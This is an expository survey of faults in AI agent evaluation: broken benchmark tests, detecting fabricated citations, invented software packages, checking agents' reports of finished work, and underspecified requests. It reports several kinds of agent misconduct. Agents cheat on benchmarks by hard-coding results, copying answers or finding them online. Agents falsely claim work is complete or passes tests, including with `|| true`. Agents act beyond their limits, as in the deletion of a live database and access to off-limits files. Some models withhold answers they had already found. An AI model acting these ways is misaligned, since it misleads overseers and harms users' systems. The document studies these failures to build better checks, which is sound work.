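OpenAI searched for such cases in its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified. It selected 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked the faults they reported. The audit found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of the problems:

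- 35.5% had tests that enforce a particular implementation, such as an unstated function name.
- 18.8% had tests for behaviour that the description doesn't mention.
- 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% rate can't be extended to the whole benchmark, because the sample consists of problems that o3 often failed. It corresponds to 82 problems, so at least 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 problems are faulty. The 362 problems outside the sample are less likely to have tests that reject correct code, since o3 solved them consistently. They may have tests that accept faulty code, but an audit of failures can't detect this, just as Wang and colleagues' study of accepted patches couldn't detect correct patches that the tests had rejected. The same benchmark can give an agent credit for faulty patches and deny it credit for correct ones, and there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

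A model can meet an unstated requirement if it learned the answer during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them needed a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added a parameter of this name around version 4.1. OpenAI also used GPT-5 to question three models about the tasks, and each could reproduce details of some descriptions or human fixes. Passing a test that depends on an unstated detail may therefore reflect a model's memory of its training data more than its programming ability.

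OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, describes a similar audit of SWE-bench Pro. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter analysed the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then had these reviewed in two ways. In the first review, AI agents ran the tests and explored the code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the total). In the second, five engineers assessed each task and formed a view before they saw the automatic analysis. They found 249 broken tasks (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged, so the counts exclude any faults in those tasks.

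Some faults were again unstated requirements, and some task descriptions pointed towards the wrong behaviour. Other tasks had tests that checked too little, so an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers chose inadequate tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review.

Models can still pass a broken task. A model with a pass rate of 80.3% passes about 587 of the benchmark's 731 tasks, but if 249 tasks are broken, only 482 are sound, so at least 105 of the passes must be on broken tasks. Tests that check too little can't account for all of these, because they were the main fault in only about 69 tasks. In the others, a model may have guessed the unstated requirement or already known the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models,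 had already stopped using the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories.

### Reading the tasks and the logs

Similar problems affect benchmarks for agents that do other kinds of work. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) offers a checklist for finding faults in tasks and scoring. One of its examples is τ-bench, which can count an empty response as a success when the right result is to leave the database unchanged.

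The paper reports that such faults can raise or lower an agent's measured performance by up to 100% in relative terms, so a true success rate of 20% could be measured as 40%. Applying the checklist to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark with a complicated scoring method, reduced the overestimate by 33%.

Logs of an agent's actions can also reveal faults. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran agents 21,730 times, using 9 models and 9 benchmarks. They used language models to search 1,634 logs from three of the benchmarks for shortcuts, tool errors and other specified behaviour. They then checked a sample of the flagged logs by hand, which can show how often a flag is right but not how many cases the search missed.

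Researchers found eight cases on AssistantBench, a benchmark of web research tasks, in which an agent had located the benchmark's answers online. On two science benchmarks, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests. A team at the University of California, Berkeley, obtained near-perfect scores on several benchmarks without solving the tasks.

The logs also show that in about 40% of the failed tasks, the agent ran into a problem with its environment, such as a crashed browser or a missing file. The score therefore partly measures the test environment, although these problems did not necessarily cause the failures. Instructions also affected the scores. AssistantBench instructs agents not to guess, and some models, including Claude Opus 4.1, declined to answer even when they had found the right information. They got the same score as agents that had found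 nothing.

A score of zero can also hide how much harm an agent does. On a typical web benchmark, an agent that declines to answer and one that reveals a user's credit-card number both score zero. Kapoor and colleagues saw agents pay with the wrong card in flight-booking tasks. Someone choosing an agent for real bookings would need to count such errors separately.

Agents that checked their own work, for example by writing tests or comparing search results, were between 13% and 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. This correlation doesn't measure how much the checks helped, because agents may be more likely to reach the checking stage on easy tasks.

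Kapoor and colleagues also found a serious mistake in their own evaluation. One of their τ-bench agents, which came with the benchmark's official code, had examples from the test tasks in its instructions. The agent's scores alone had not revealed the problem. The researchers discovered it only after they had paid for the runs, and they excluded the agent's results.

### One model, three results

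Evaluators who detect cheating must still decide how to score it. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, at which the model succeeds half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that it had detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication.

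R&D World gives the estimates that METR obtained under three scoring rules:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Leave it out of the data | 71 hours |
| Count it as success | more than 270 hours |

The choice of rule can change the result. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of the same length, solving three honestly, cheating on five and failing two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, as it does under METR's standard rule, 80% if cheating counts as success, and 60% if the five cheating attempts are left out. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate is 50%, so the model's horizon would be shorter than these tasks under METR's standard rule and longer under the other two.

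The estimate is especially sensitive for long tasks, since only 5 of METR's 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed the data for several long tasks. The resulting estimate of 71 hours has a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, which is too wide to be very informative. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

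Counting a pass obtained by cheating as a failure makes sense for someone who wants the work done, because such a pass is worth nothing to them. Someone who wants to know what the model is capable of may find 11.3 hours too low, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had not cheated. All three rules also depend on METR's ability to detect cheating, since any successful cheating it missed counts as an honest success.

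## Experiments on checks for invented claims

A checker can test code by running it, but it can't test a written claim that way. If an agent writes that a paper found a certain effect, the checker needs evidence from bibliographic databases, the paper itself or the agent's logs.

### Five checks on one citation

Suppose an agent's report contains this invented sentence: "Weber (2021) found that balance training reduced falls by 25%, 'a clinically important reduction'." A verification layer can check it in five steps, starting with the most mechanical:

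1. The source exists. A program looks up the DOI or searches databases for the title.
2. Its details match. The program compares the authors, year and journal with the database record.
3. The quoted words occur in it. The program searches the full text for the phrase, ignoring line breaks and hyphenation.
4. The number is right. If the paper reports 40 falls without training and 30 with it, in groups of equal size, the program can compute (40 − 30)/40 = 25%.
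5. The passage supports the claim. Weber may have found the effect only in patients over 80, which the sentence leaves out.

Software can settle the first three if it has the records and the full text. The fourth requires judgment, because someone has to decide that 40 and 30 are the right numbers to compare. The fifth needs a person or a model judge. Even if a citation passes all five, the answer that cites it may address the wrong question.

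*Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (Ali and Elawady, 2026) similarly divides the faults into sources that don't exist, real sources with corrupted details, and real sources that don't support the claim. It recommends checking a student's whole bibliography for the first two and only spot-checking for the third, which takes much more work. In a pilot, Ali and Elawady planted ten nonexistent references and ten with corrupted details among 100 citations from dissertations. Claude flagged all ten nonexistent references and Gemini flagged nine, but both chatbots flagged only some of the corrupted ones. Ali and Elawady don't report how many real references the chatbots flagged by mistake.

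### HALLMARK

Kim and colleagues' benchmark HALLMARK covers the first two steps. It has 2,526 bibliography entries, 1,036 real and 1,490 faulty. The real ones come mostly from five machine-learning conferences. The researchers made most of the faulty ones by altering real entries or having language models write false ones, and took 108 from published papers.

The faults fall into 14 types, ranked by how much work a person would have to do to find them. The easy ones include a DOI that leads nowhere and authors called John Doe and Jane Smith. A harder type attaches the wrong authors to a real title. The hardest include titles that are off by a word or two, such as "Attention Is All You Want" for "Attention Is All You Need", and wholly invented papers with plausible details.

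Six sub-tests record what is wrong with each entry by checking whether the DOI resolves, the title exists, the authors match, the venue is real and correct, the required fields are present, and the databases agree. The "Want" example fails the title and database tests but passes the other four, so a checker that only looks up the DOI would accept it.

The table shows some of the results from the main comparison, which used 1,119 entries.

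| Checker | Detection rate | False rejection |
|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup alone | 21.8% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no lookups | 47.6% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, no lookups | 90.6% | 15.4% |
| GPT-5.1, no lookups | 83.7% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.1 with database lookups | 96.7% | 47.8% |
| Rule-based checker | 82.0% | 5.1% |
| Rule-based checker, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 on uncertain entries | 99.0% | 3.7% |

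The DOI lookup misses most of the faulty entries but rarely rejects a real one. A small simulation from July 2026 that has not been peer reviewed produced a more extreme version of this pattern. Its rules started each source at 100 points and deducted some for age, a suspicious web domain or signs of conspiracy content. They rejected 19 of 52 invented sources and none of about 48 real ones. The other 33 invented sources passed, often because they made false health claims without using any of the telltale words. By the rule of three, zero rejections among 48 real sources can at best rule out a false-rejection rate above about 6%.

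In HALLMARK, the models were worst at detecting wrong authors and near-miss titles. The median model missed a third of one type and almost half of the other. Detecting these errors requires the exact bibliographic record, which a database contains but a model may have only partly memorized. The rule-based checker caught 98.5% of the wrong author lists, while GPT-5.1 caught 44.8%.

The combination in the last row is a cascade. The rule-based checker decided 882 entries and passed the other 237 to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could make up to five tool calls for each. Sonnet decided 153 of them, and the score counts the remaining 84 as rejected. The cascade's scores are an upper bound, like the rule-based checker's own, because the benchmark's sub-tests partly mirror that checker's steps. On a second set of 831 entries, the cascade again detected 99.0%, with a false-rejection rate of 5.8%.

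Both sets come from the same field. When Kim and colleagues ran the test on biomedical papers, the rule-based checker abstained on 71% of the real references because it couldn't confirm their details in its databases. With Sonnet deciding the uncertain cases, the cascade detected 97.5% of the faults but rejected 18.9% of the real references.

In another version, Kim and colleagues put the checker's report into GPT-5.1's prompt and let the model decide every entry, so the checker's verdict was no longer binding, in Afoud and Wu's terms. The model caught only 47.8% of the wrong author lists, even though the report identified nearly all of them. It often dismissed the mismatches as database errors.

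Models' verdicts were also less stable than a program's. Kim and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.7 in May 2026 and again in September, with the same prompt, entries and settings. Its false-rejection rate rose from 7.2% to 15.4% and its detection rate from 75.2% to 90.6%, which they attribute to changes in the service behind the model's name. Verdicts also depended on the wording of the prompt. On a sample of 150 entries, shorter instructions cut GPT-5.1's false-rejection rate from 58.0% to 21.2% but also lowered its detection rate from 91.4% to 72.0%.

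Models that rely on memory have particular trouble with recent papers. GPT-5.1 rejected 41.1% of real entries from 2021–2023 and 75.9% of those from 2024–2025. In a test with biomedical papers from 2026, the models gave the date as a reason for 89% of their false rejections, for example that 2026 is in the future.

### Why lookups raised false rejection

With database access, GPT-5.1 caught more faults but also rejected more real references. Its rejection rate for real references rose by only about seven percentage points, because it already rejected so many without lookups. The effect is clearer for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which rejected 12.7% of real entries by itself and 43.1% when it could call the rule-based checker as a tool.

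The models tended to reject an entry as soon as one search found nothing, but every database has gaps. If three databases each lack 10% of real papers, and the gaps are independent, then 27% of real papers are missing from at least one database and only 0.1% are missing from all three. Searching more databases therefore makes it more likely that at least one search for a real paper will find nothing.

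Kim and colleagues tested this explanation without a model. A program searched three databases for each title and applied three different rules to the same results:

| Reject the entry if | Detection rate | False rejection |
|---|---|---|
| any database lacks it | 83.5% | 72.9% |
| most databases lack it | 41.7% | 20.1% |
| all three lack it | 25.1% | 4.9% |

The rule for combining the lookups thus changes the false rejection rate by a factor of 15. But requiring all three databases to lack the title makes the program miss most faults, since many faulty entries carry a real title. The rule-based checker avoids this problem by also rejecting entries that a record contradicts, for example when a database lists the title with different authors.

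A checker can also mistake a failed lookup for a missing paper. During the experiments, the database Semantic Scholar rejected Kim and colleagues' access key on every request. A checker that treats such an error as "no record found" will reject real references whenever a service is down.

### How many flags are right

The formula given earlier for the precision of a rejection becomes simpler when written in odds. With $p$ the share of faulty references, $D$ the detection rate and $R$ the false-rejection rate,

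$$\frac{\text{right flags}}{\text{wrong flags}} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{D}{R}.$$

For the cascade, $D/R = 0.990/0.037 \approx 26.8$. If 1% of references are faulty, the odds that a flag is right are $\frac{1}{99} \times 26.8 \approx 0.27$, so about 21% of the cascade's flags are right. The table gives the same calculation for other checkers and other shares of faulty references.

| Checker | $D/R$ | 2% faulty | 1% faulty | 0.1% faulty |
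|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup alone | 5.1 | 9% | 5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.1 with database lookups | 2.0 | 4% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Rule-based checker | 16.1 | 25% | 14% | 1.6% |
| Cascade | 26.8 | 35% | 21% | 2.6% |

If 0.1% of references are faulty, a batch of 100,000 contains 100 faulty ones. The cascade would find 99 of them and also flag about 3,700 real ones. These numbers are based on its best results. At a 1% fault rate, 15% of its flags would be correct with the 5.8% false-rejection rate from the second set, and only 5% with the biomedical rates.

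This fits Kim and colleagues' estimate that, at a 2% fault rate, one in every six to ten flags from the best independent checkers is a real fault. They also found that the checkers rank essentially the same at different fault rates. This follows from the formula, because $p$ affects every checker equally and only $D/R$ differs between them. The true share of faulty references is uncertain because published audits mostly count affected papers instead of references.

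If a missed invention does much more harm than an unnecessary check, and reviewers have time, Kim and colleagues recommend choosing a checker for high detection rather than high $D/R$, despite its false alarms. They also treat a flag as a reason for human review, since a flag amounts to an accusation against a named author. At a false-rejection rate of 3.7%, a paper with 40 sound references would have about a 78% chance of at least one false flag if the errors were independent.

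### What counts as an invented citation

In four of HALLMARK's 14 types, the citation describes a real work inaccurately, for example by naming the wrong conference or leaving out some authors. A copy editor would want to catch all of these errors, but someone screening for fabricated sources may not care about them, because a reader could still find the paper.

Kim and colleagues rescored 20 checkers on the second set under three definitions, using the Matthews correlation coefficient. This measure accounts for all four combinations of verdict and truth, and equals 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for guessing.

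| Treatment of the four types | Cascade | Rule-based checker |
|---|---|---|
| Faults to be caught | 0.941 | 0.738 |
| Left out of the test | 0.936 | 0.845 |
| Sound entries, so flags on them are errors | 0.668 | 0.688 |

The cascade flagged 99.3% of the entries of these types, and the rule-based checker flagged 59.7%. Flagging more of them helps the cascade under the first definition but hurts it under the third, where the rule-based checker ranks first. Sixteen of the 20 checkers change rank between these two definitions.

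The division into four and ten types can be disputed. Kim and colleagues classify a real title with the wrong authors as an invention, but under the 2026 guidance of the machine-learning conference ICML, a swapped author list doesn't make a reference hallucinated.

### Clean records and real reference lists

Most of HALLMARK's entries are tidy database records, some with planted errors. In *CiteAudit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared such material with references from actual manuscripts. Their generated test set has 3,586 real references from official bibliographic records and 2,500 altered ones. Their real-world set has 2,889 correct references and 467 faulty ones that occurred naturally.

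| Checker | False rejection, generated set | False rejection, real-world set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0% (0 of 3,586) | 47.7% (1,379 of 2,889) |
| GPTZero, a commercial checker | 17.4% | 47.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.8% | 26.2% |
| Shi and colleagues' own system | 3.8% | 5.2% |

On the generated set, GPT-5.2 has a detection rate of 91.4% and no false rejections, but on the real-world set it rejects almost half of the correct references. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changes in the opposite direction, so the real-world set isn't simply harder for every checker. Real reference lists contain abbreviations, missing fields and preprints that later appeared elsewhere, and checkers handle these differently.

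Shi and colleagues argue that the generated set imitates the real one well, because GPTZero detected the same share of faulty references in both (72.4%). But this comparison leaves out the false-rejection rates, which differ widely in the same experiments and determine how many flags are right. A test with planted errors can therefore estimate well how many faults a checker finds, but not how often it flags a valid reference. Shi and colleagues' own system, which searches the web and then scholarly databases, performed best, though they also designed the test.

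Studies that count how often models invent references also use such checks. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for references in four fields and searched for them in three databases. Depending on the model, between 11.4% and 56.8% of the references had no confirmed match. A match is confirmed if it scores at least 80 points, with 60 given for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year. A reference with the right title and year is therefore confirmed even if every author is wrong.

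A reference without a match isn't necessarily invented either. Naser had another model search the web for 75 references that the program had classified as hallucinated, and the model found 8 of them to be real. Because a model made these judgments, they give only a rough estimate of the program's error, but they suggest that the measured rates of invented references are somewhat too high.

### Splitting a text into claims

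Many factual statements in an answer have no citation. FActScore, a method published in 2023, checks such statements one at a time. A language model splits the text into "atomic" facts, each with a single piece of information, and compares each fact with a knowledge source. For example, "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw and won two Nobel Prizes" becomes two facts. The score is the share of facts that the source supports.

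FActScore's method of splitting text into claims works only for biographies, according to *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026). SAFE (2024) extended the approach to other subjects. It extracts claims, rewrites vague references such as "she" or "the company", discards claims that aren't relevant to the question, and searches the web for evidence on the rest. Critics found that the relevance filter also discards many claims that could have been checked.

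Newer methods try to fix particular steps. VeriScore extracts only claims that evidence could confirm or refute, and reads the neighbouring sentences when extracting them, which makes the rewriting step unnecessary. According to *ElementCheck* (2026), FaStFact extracts claims from larger chunks of text and uses the model's confidence to skip some searches. It also reads longer parts of the documents it finds, because a search snippet may leave out the decisive sentence. VeriFact (2025) prepares a set of facts that a good answer should contain, according to *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026). This addresses a weakness of scoring by the share of supported facts, which gives full marks to an answer with only one safe fact.

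In these methods, a model splits an answer into claims and judges each one, and it can make mistakes at either step. Splitting seems to be the easier step. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports that two researchers compared 410 extracted claims with the 15 answers they came from. Only one claim misstated the answer, and another 13 made no sense without their context. The comparison didn't measure how often a model and a human annotator agree on whether a claim is true, which is the harder question for a verification layer.

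### Invented software packages

Models that write code sometimes refer to packages that don't exist. A package is ready-made software that a programmer installs by name from a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Anyone can register an unused name, so an attacker can find names that models tend to invent and publish malware under them. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting.

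Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave nearly 40,000 programming questions to each of five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. The models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names in their answers. On the same questions, commercial models from 2024 had averaged 5.2% and open-source models 21.7%. The models' ranking depends on the denominator. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest share of invented names among the package names it mentioned, but the lowest share of answers containing an invented name, because it gave no usable code for 31.5% of the questions.

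Even a check as simple as looking up a name in a registry can give wrong results, and Churilov had to correct his earlier ones. He had first compared the names with stored lists from 2025, which lacked packages registered later. He had also counted some correct code as faulty, because the name in a program's import line can differ from the name of the package. For example, `import skimage` is correct Python, but the package to install is called `scikit-image`. Fixing these faults lowered every model's measured rate of invented names by about a fifth.

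The new version queries each registry in two ways, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart, and treats a name as absent only if all four results show that it is absent. Server errors and timeouts count as unknown. The new version also compares the date a package first appeared with the date of the model's answer, so a name that someone registered afterwards still counts as invented.

This last step matters because a lookup at installation time would approve a dangerous package if an attacker had already registered the invented name. Churilov found that others had registered about 1% of the invented names within six months, and one of these packages contained malware. At least 23 names that the models suggested had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

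In *Names Can Hurt* (2026), a classifier flagged 179 package mentions in the output of models that run on a user's own computer. Half of them referred to names that exist on PyPI, so a check that only looks up whether a name exists would have passed them. The classifier flagged these for suspicious metadata, and some may be harmless. One was `pil`, which resembles Pillow, a widely used image library. A stricter check would compare each name with a list of packages that the organisation has already approved, but it would also reject many good packages that nobody has reviewed yet.

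### False reports of finished work

When a coding agent reports that all tests pass, a program can compare that claim with the tool log. Most commands return an exit code when they finish, which is zero for success and another number for failure. The program must confirm that the agent ran the tests, that the exit code was zero, and that the agent didn't change the code afterwards.

Each of these conditions can fail without any visible error. If the agent adds `|| true` to the test command, the exit code is zero even if the tests fail. If it pipes the output to another program to shorten it, the shell normally returns that program's exit code. It is therefore safer for the verification layer to rerun the tests itself on the files the agent delivered.

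*AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build or modify other agents, contains a case of the third condition. GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its finished program produced the required output for both development cases, but it had never run the version it delivered. A verification layer could catch this by comparing the hash of the delivered file with the hashes of the files the agent had tested.

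Even simple rules for reading logs can be interpreted in different ways, so two deterministic programs that implement the same rules may give different results. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) uses fixed text patterns to find test runs, their results and claims of success. By these rules, agents ran at least one test on 99.7% of first attempts, and on 61.3% of first attempts the last run passed and the agent then claimed success. A second, independent implementation of the rules gave 56.3% for the latter figure.

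How often agents misreport their work depends heavily on the definition of misreporting. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) gave coding agents small repositories, each with a shortcut that makes the job look finished, and compared their final messages with what they had changed on disk. In 12 runs, most of the 14 configurations never reported the job as done after taking the shortcut, and the worst did so twice.

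Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, found a much higher rate in real conversations between developers and agents. They drew 435 work reports at random and compared every claim about the work with the earlier conversation and tool records. In 162 reports (37.2%), at least one claim was false or went beyond what the records showed. The two results are compatible because the lower rate covers a single kind of false report on small tasks, while the higher rate covers any report on real work with at least one unsupported claim.

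Yang and colleagues also studied 339 claims that agents had retracted or corrected after a user objected. Most (69.3%) overstated how well the task had gone. In one case, a user's database lacked some tables. The agent added code to create them and reported that they would now exist in time. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because every instruction began with a comment and the new code skipped any that did. Starting the server and looking for the tables would have exposed the problem, but comparing the report with the exit codes would not, since the agent had made the edit it described.

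Such mistakes added an average of 4.3 messages to the users' conversations. The cases come from users who noticed a problem, so they don't measure how many false claims went unchallenged.

*AgentSWE* compared the builders' final reports with the run records. All nine unsupported reports claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure was contradicted. In a separate group of tasks, the finished agents described their own actions to the user. In 13 of the 33 runs that delivered an agent, at least one of its descriptions contradicted the logs or files. A verification layer with limited time would do better to check claims of success first.

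An agent can deliver a correct result and still misreport facts in its explanation. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) reports an experiment in which all 122 final labels that agents delivered were right, but 16 of the responses misreported facts. A check on the label alone would have accepted them all, and any agent or developer who then relied on one of those 16 explanations would have started from a false statement.

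Because exit codes cover only some of these claims, Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, a model judge, for the rest. It splits a work report into claims and compares each one with the records from before the report. They tested it on 419 human-labelled reports using macro-F1, which combines precision and detection rate and averages the result over faithful and unfaithful reports. FaithDetector scored 93.1%, about 13 points more than the same model given a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims. One researcher labelled the reports and a second verified the labels. Both were on the team that designed the detector, so an outside test might find less agreement.

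## Experiments on unstated assumptions

Suppose a manager asks an agent for the average order value in March. The agent leaves out cancelled orders, computes 84 dollars and reports that figure. The query runs, the arithmetic is right, and nothing in the report is false. But the answer is wrong for the manager if she wanted cancelled orders included.

A program that compares the agent's claims with its logs won't catch the assumption, because the agent claimed nothing about cancelled orders. A test may miss it too, because an agent or colleague who writes the test from the same one-line request will probably also leave out cancelled orders. (Some SWE-bench tests have the opposite problem and require a detail that the request doesn't mention.) To catch the assumption, a tester has to know what the manager meant.

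### Removing information from a complete task

In these experiments, researchers start from a complete task. They remove a detail from the request, leave the rest of the task unchanged, and score the agent's work against the original version.

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) automated the method for long tasks. A language model splits a request into pieces of information and estimates how much each one matters and how easily an agent could guess it. The model then deletes one or two pieces or replaces them with vague words such as "the file". Agents attempt each altered request several times. If every run fails, the missing detail is critical. If some runs succeed but others end differently, the request is "divergent". If all runs succeed, the missing detail is harmless.

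Shortening a request can also turn it into a valid request for something else. If "find all users aged 18 to 34" becomes "find all users", an agent that lists everyone has done what it was told but fails the original test. Pu and colleagues use a model judge to find requests on which all runs reach the same result and that result satisfies the shortened wording. They discarded 18 such requests out of 233 candidates from one benchmark. The other labels depend partly on chance, because an agent with a 30% success rate still fails three runs in a row about a third of the time.

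The final collection has 285 shortened requests from three benchmarks. On the tool-use benchmark MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5 solved all of the original tasks in at least one of three runs, but only 47% of the shortened ones. When it could question a simulated user who knew the missing details, it solved 78%. The drop is this large partly because Pu and colleagues kept only tasks that Opus had already solved, and for half of the shortened requests they picked cases in which every trial run had failed.

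### Finished work that breaks an unstated rule

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of missing information: the goal (what to produce), the context (which data and tools to use) and the constraints (what the agent must not do). For each of 48 tasks, the researchers wrote a complete version and six incomplete ones, each with one kind of information vague or missing. They ran five models in each of four harnesses, three times per version, for 20,160 runs in total.

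Each run gets two scores. Completion means that the required output exists and the agent took the required steps. Compliance means that the log contains no forbidden action. In one task, the agent must create a directory, apply default access rules to it and validate the resulting permissions. One agent made four of the five required tool calls but skipped the validation, so its run was compliant but incomplete. Another did everything required but also opened a private user profile and an audit file that were off limits, so its run was complete but not compliant.

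| Information in the request | Completion | Compliance | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal vague | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context vague | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints vague | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

On average across the vague and missing versions, unclear goals lowered completion by 57.2 percentage points. Unclear constraints lowered completion by 2.1 points and compliance by 73.0 points. A verification layer that checks only whether the work is finished would stop most of the failures caused by unclear goals. With missing constraints, it would accept 77.5% of the runs, and every one of those runs broke a rule.

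The 73 points overstate the effect of leaving a rule out, because the researchers changed more than that. In a meeting-scheduling task, the complete version includes a warning that one tool exposes private account information the agent doesn't need. The version without constraints drops this warning and adds an instruction to use any readiness or validation material that looks useful. An agent that opened the private profile was arguably following instructions.

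Agents that asked a question in this experiment got no reply, so most of those runs ended unfinished. To estimate what a reply would have achieved, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of every run that contained a question with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete task. For example, a failed run that contained a question counts as two thirds of a success if the agent succeeded in two of its three runs on the complete task. By this estimate, the success rate rises from 12.5% to 36.6% when goals are missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when constraints are missing. Agents rarely asked about constraints, perhaps because nothing in the request suggested that there were any.

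The estimate assumes that the reply supplies all the missing information and that the agent then works as if it had known this from the start. It also leaves out any forbidden action the agent took before asking, so it is probably too optimistic.

How often agents asked questions depended more on the harness than on the model. Agents asked a question in 26.6% of runs on incomplete tasks in the NullClaw harness, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. Results on complete tasks also did not reliably predict results on incomplete ones. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the two highest success rates of the five models on complete tasks, but the two lowest on incomplete tasks.

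### Well-supported answers to the wrong question

Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied what people leave out when they question a research agent, which searches the literature and writes a report with citations. Three junior researchers used the agent DR Tulu for two weeks on questions from their own work. Whenever an answer disappointed them, they revised the question and asked again. This produced 203 pairs of first and last versions, and in 176 of them the last version contained information missing from the first. The missing information was most often the scope, such as a period or a population (45% of the 176), followed by a precise technical term (37%) and a preference about the answer (33%). The pairs come only from questions whose first answer disappointed the researchers, so they don't show how often questions are incomplete in general.

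Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of detail from the questions in three benchmarks and called the result Underspec-DR. They gave three agents both the complete and the incomplete questions, and a model judge scored every answer against the needs expressed in the complete question. On ResearchQA, DR Tulu's average score fell from 0.79 with the complete questions to 0.62 without the scope, and to 0.29 without any of the three kinds of detail.

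Citation precision, the share of cited documents that support the claims they are cited for, hardly changed. With all three kinds of detail removed, it went from 50.5% to 50.9% for DR Tulu and from 70.9% to 68.8% for an agent based on GPT-5.4. Neither change was statistically significant, though this doesn't prove that there was no effect. The citations weren't very reliable to begin with, but checking them would have given almost no sign that the answers had become much less useful.

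One question was about inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, for patients who bleed after a tonsil operation. When the mention of surgery was removed, DR Tulu's answer was mostly about patients who cough up blood from their lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. A source check can confirm every citation in such an answer and pass it, even though it answers the wrong question.

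The agent could not have known about the tonsils, so a low score here doesn't mean it reasoned badly. Some gaps did no harm. In another question, DR Tulu's score rose from 0.59 to 0.84 when the researchers replaced "sodium hydroxide" with "a base" and "zeolite" with "a mineral adsorbent".

An agent can ask about a missing detail, state an assumption and continue, or answer as if nothing were missing. The table shows how often each happened on ResearchQA when all three kinds of detail were absent. A language model classified the responses, and its labels agreed closely with human labels on a sample of 192.

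| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Noticed nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |

The shares varied between benchmarks. On DeepResearch Bench, the agents showed no sign of noticing the gap in 48% to 80% of their responses, and DR Tulu stated an assumption in 51%.

Stating an assumption wasn't associated with better answers. For three of the four kinds of incomplete question, scores fell further when the agent stated an assumption than when it didn't notice the gap. This doesn't show that stating assumptions does harm, because agents may notice only the worst gaps. Stating an assumption also gives the reader a chance to object, which the scores don't measure.

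### Actions on the wrong target

A wrong assumption in a report may waste some of the reader's time, but one made before a deletion can do much more harm. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a reported 2026 incident in which an agent at the company PocketOS was working on a task in a test environment when it deleted the company's live database and its backups.

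The UnderSpecBench benchmark contains 69 maintenance tasks, such as deleting an old branch (a separate line of work in a code project) or rolling back a release. Each task has 32 wordings, for a total of 2,208 prompts. The wordings vary in how clearly they state the action, how precisely they identify the target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread to shared systems. After each run, a program compares the environment with its earlier state to determine whether the agent changed the intended object, changed another one, or did more than the task required.

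Ji and colleagues tested five combinations of a coding agent and a model. Among runs in which the agent acted, it crossed at least one of these boundaries in 55.8% to 67.8%, depending on the combination. The paper's abstract gives the same range as a share of all runs. Vague targets caused most of the actions on wrong objects. Wording that pointed to shared or live systems barely reduced the agents' willingness to act.

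These rates aren't estimates of how often agents go wrong in everyday work, because only 2 of the 32 wordings fully specify both the action and the target. The agents also ran without any request for confirmation, so the results depend on their own restraint.

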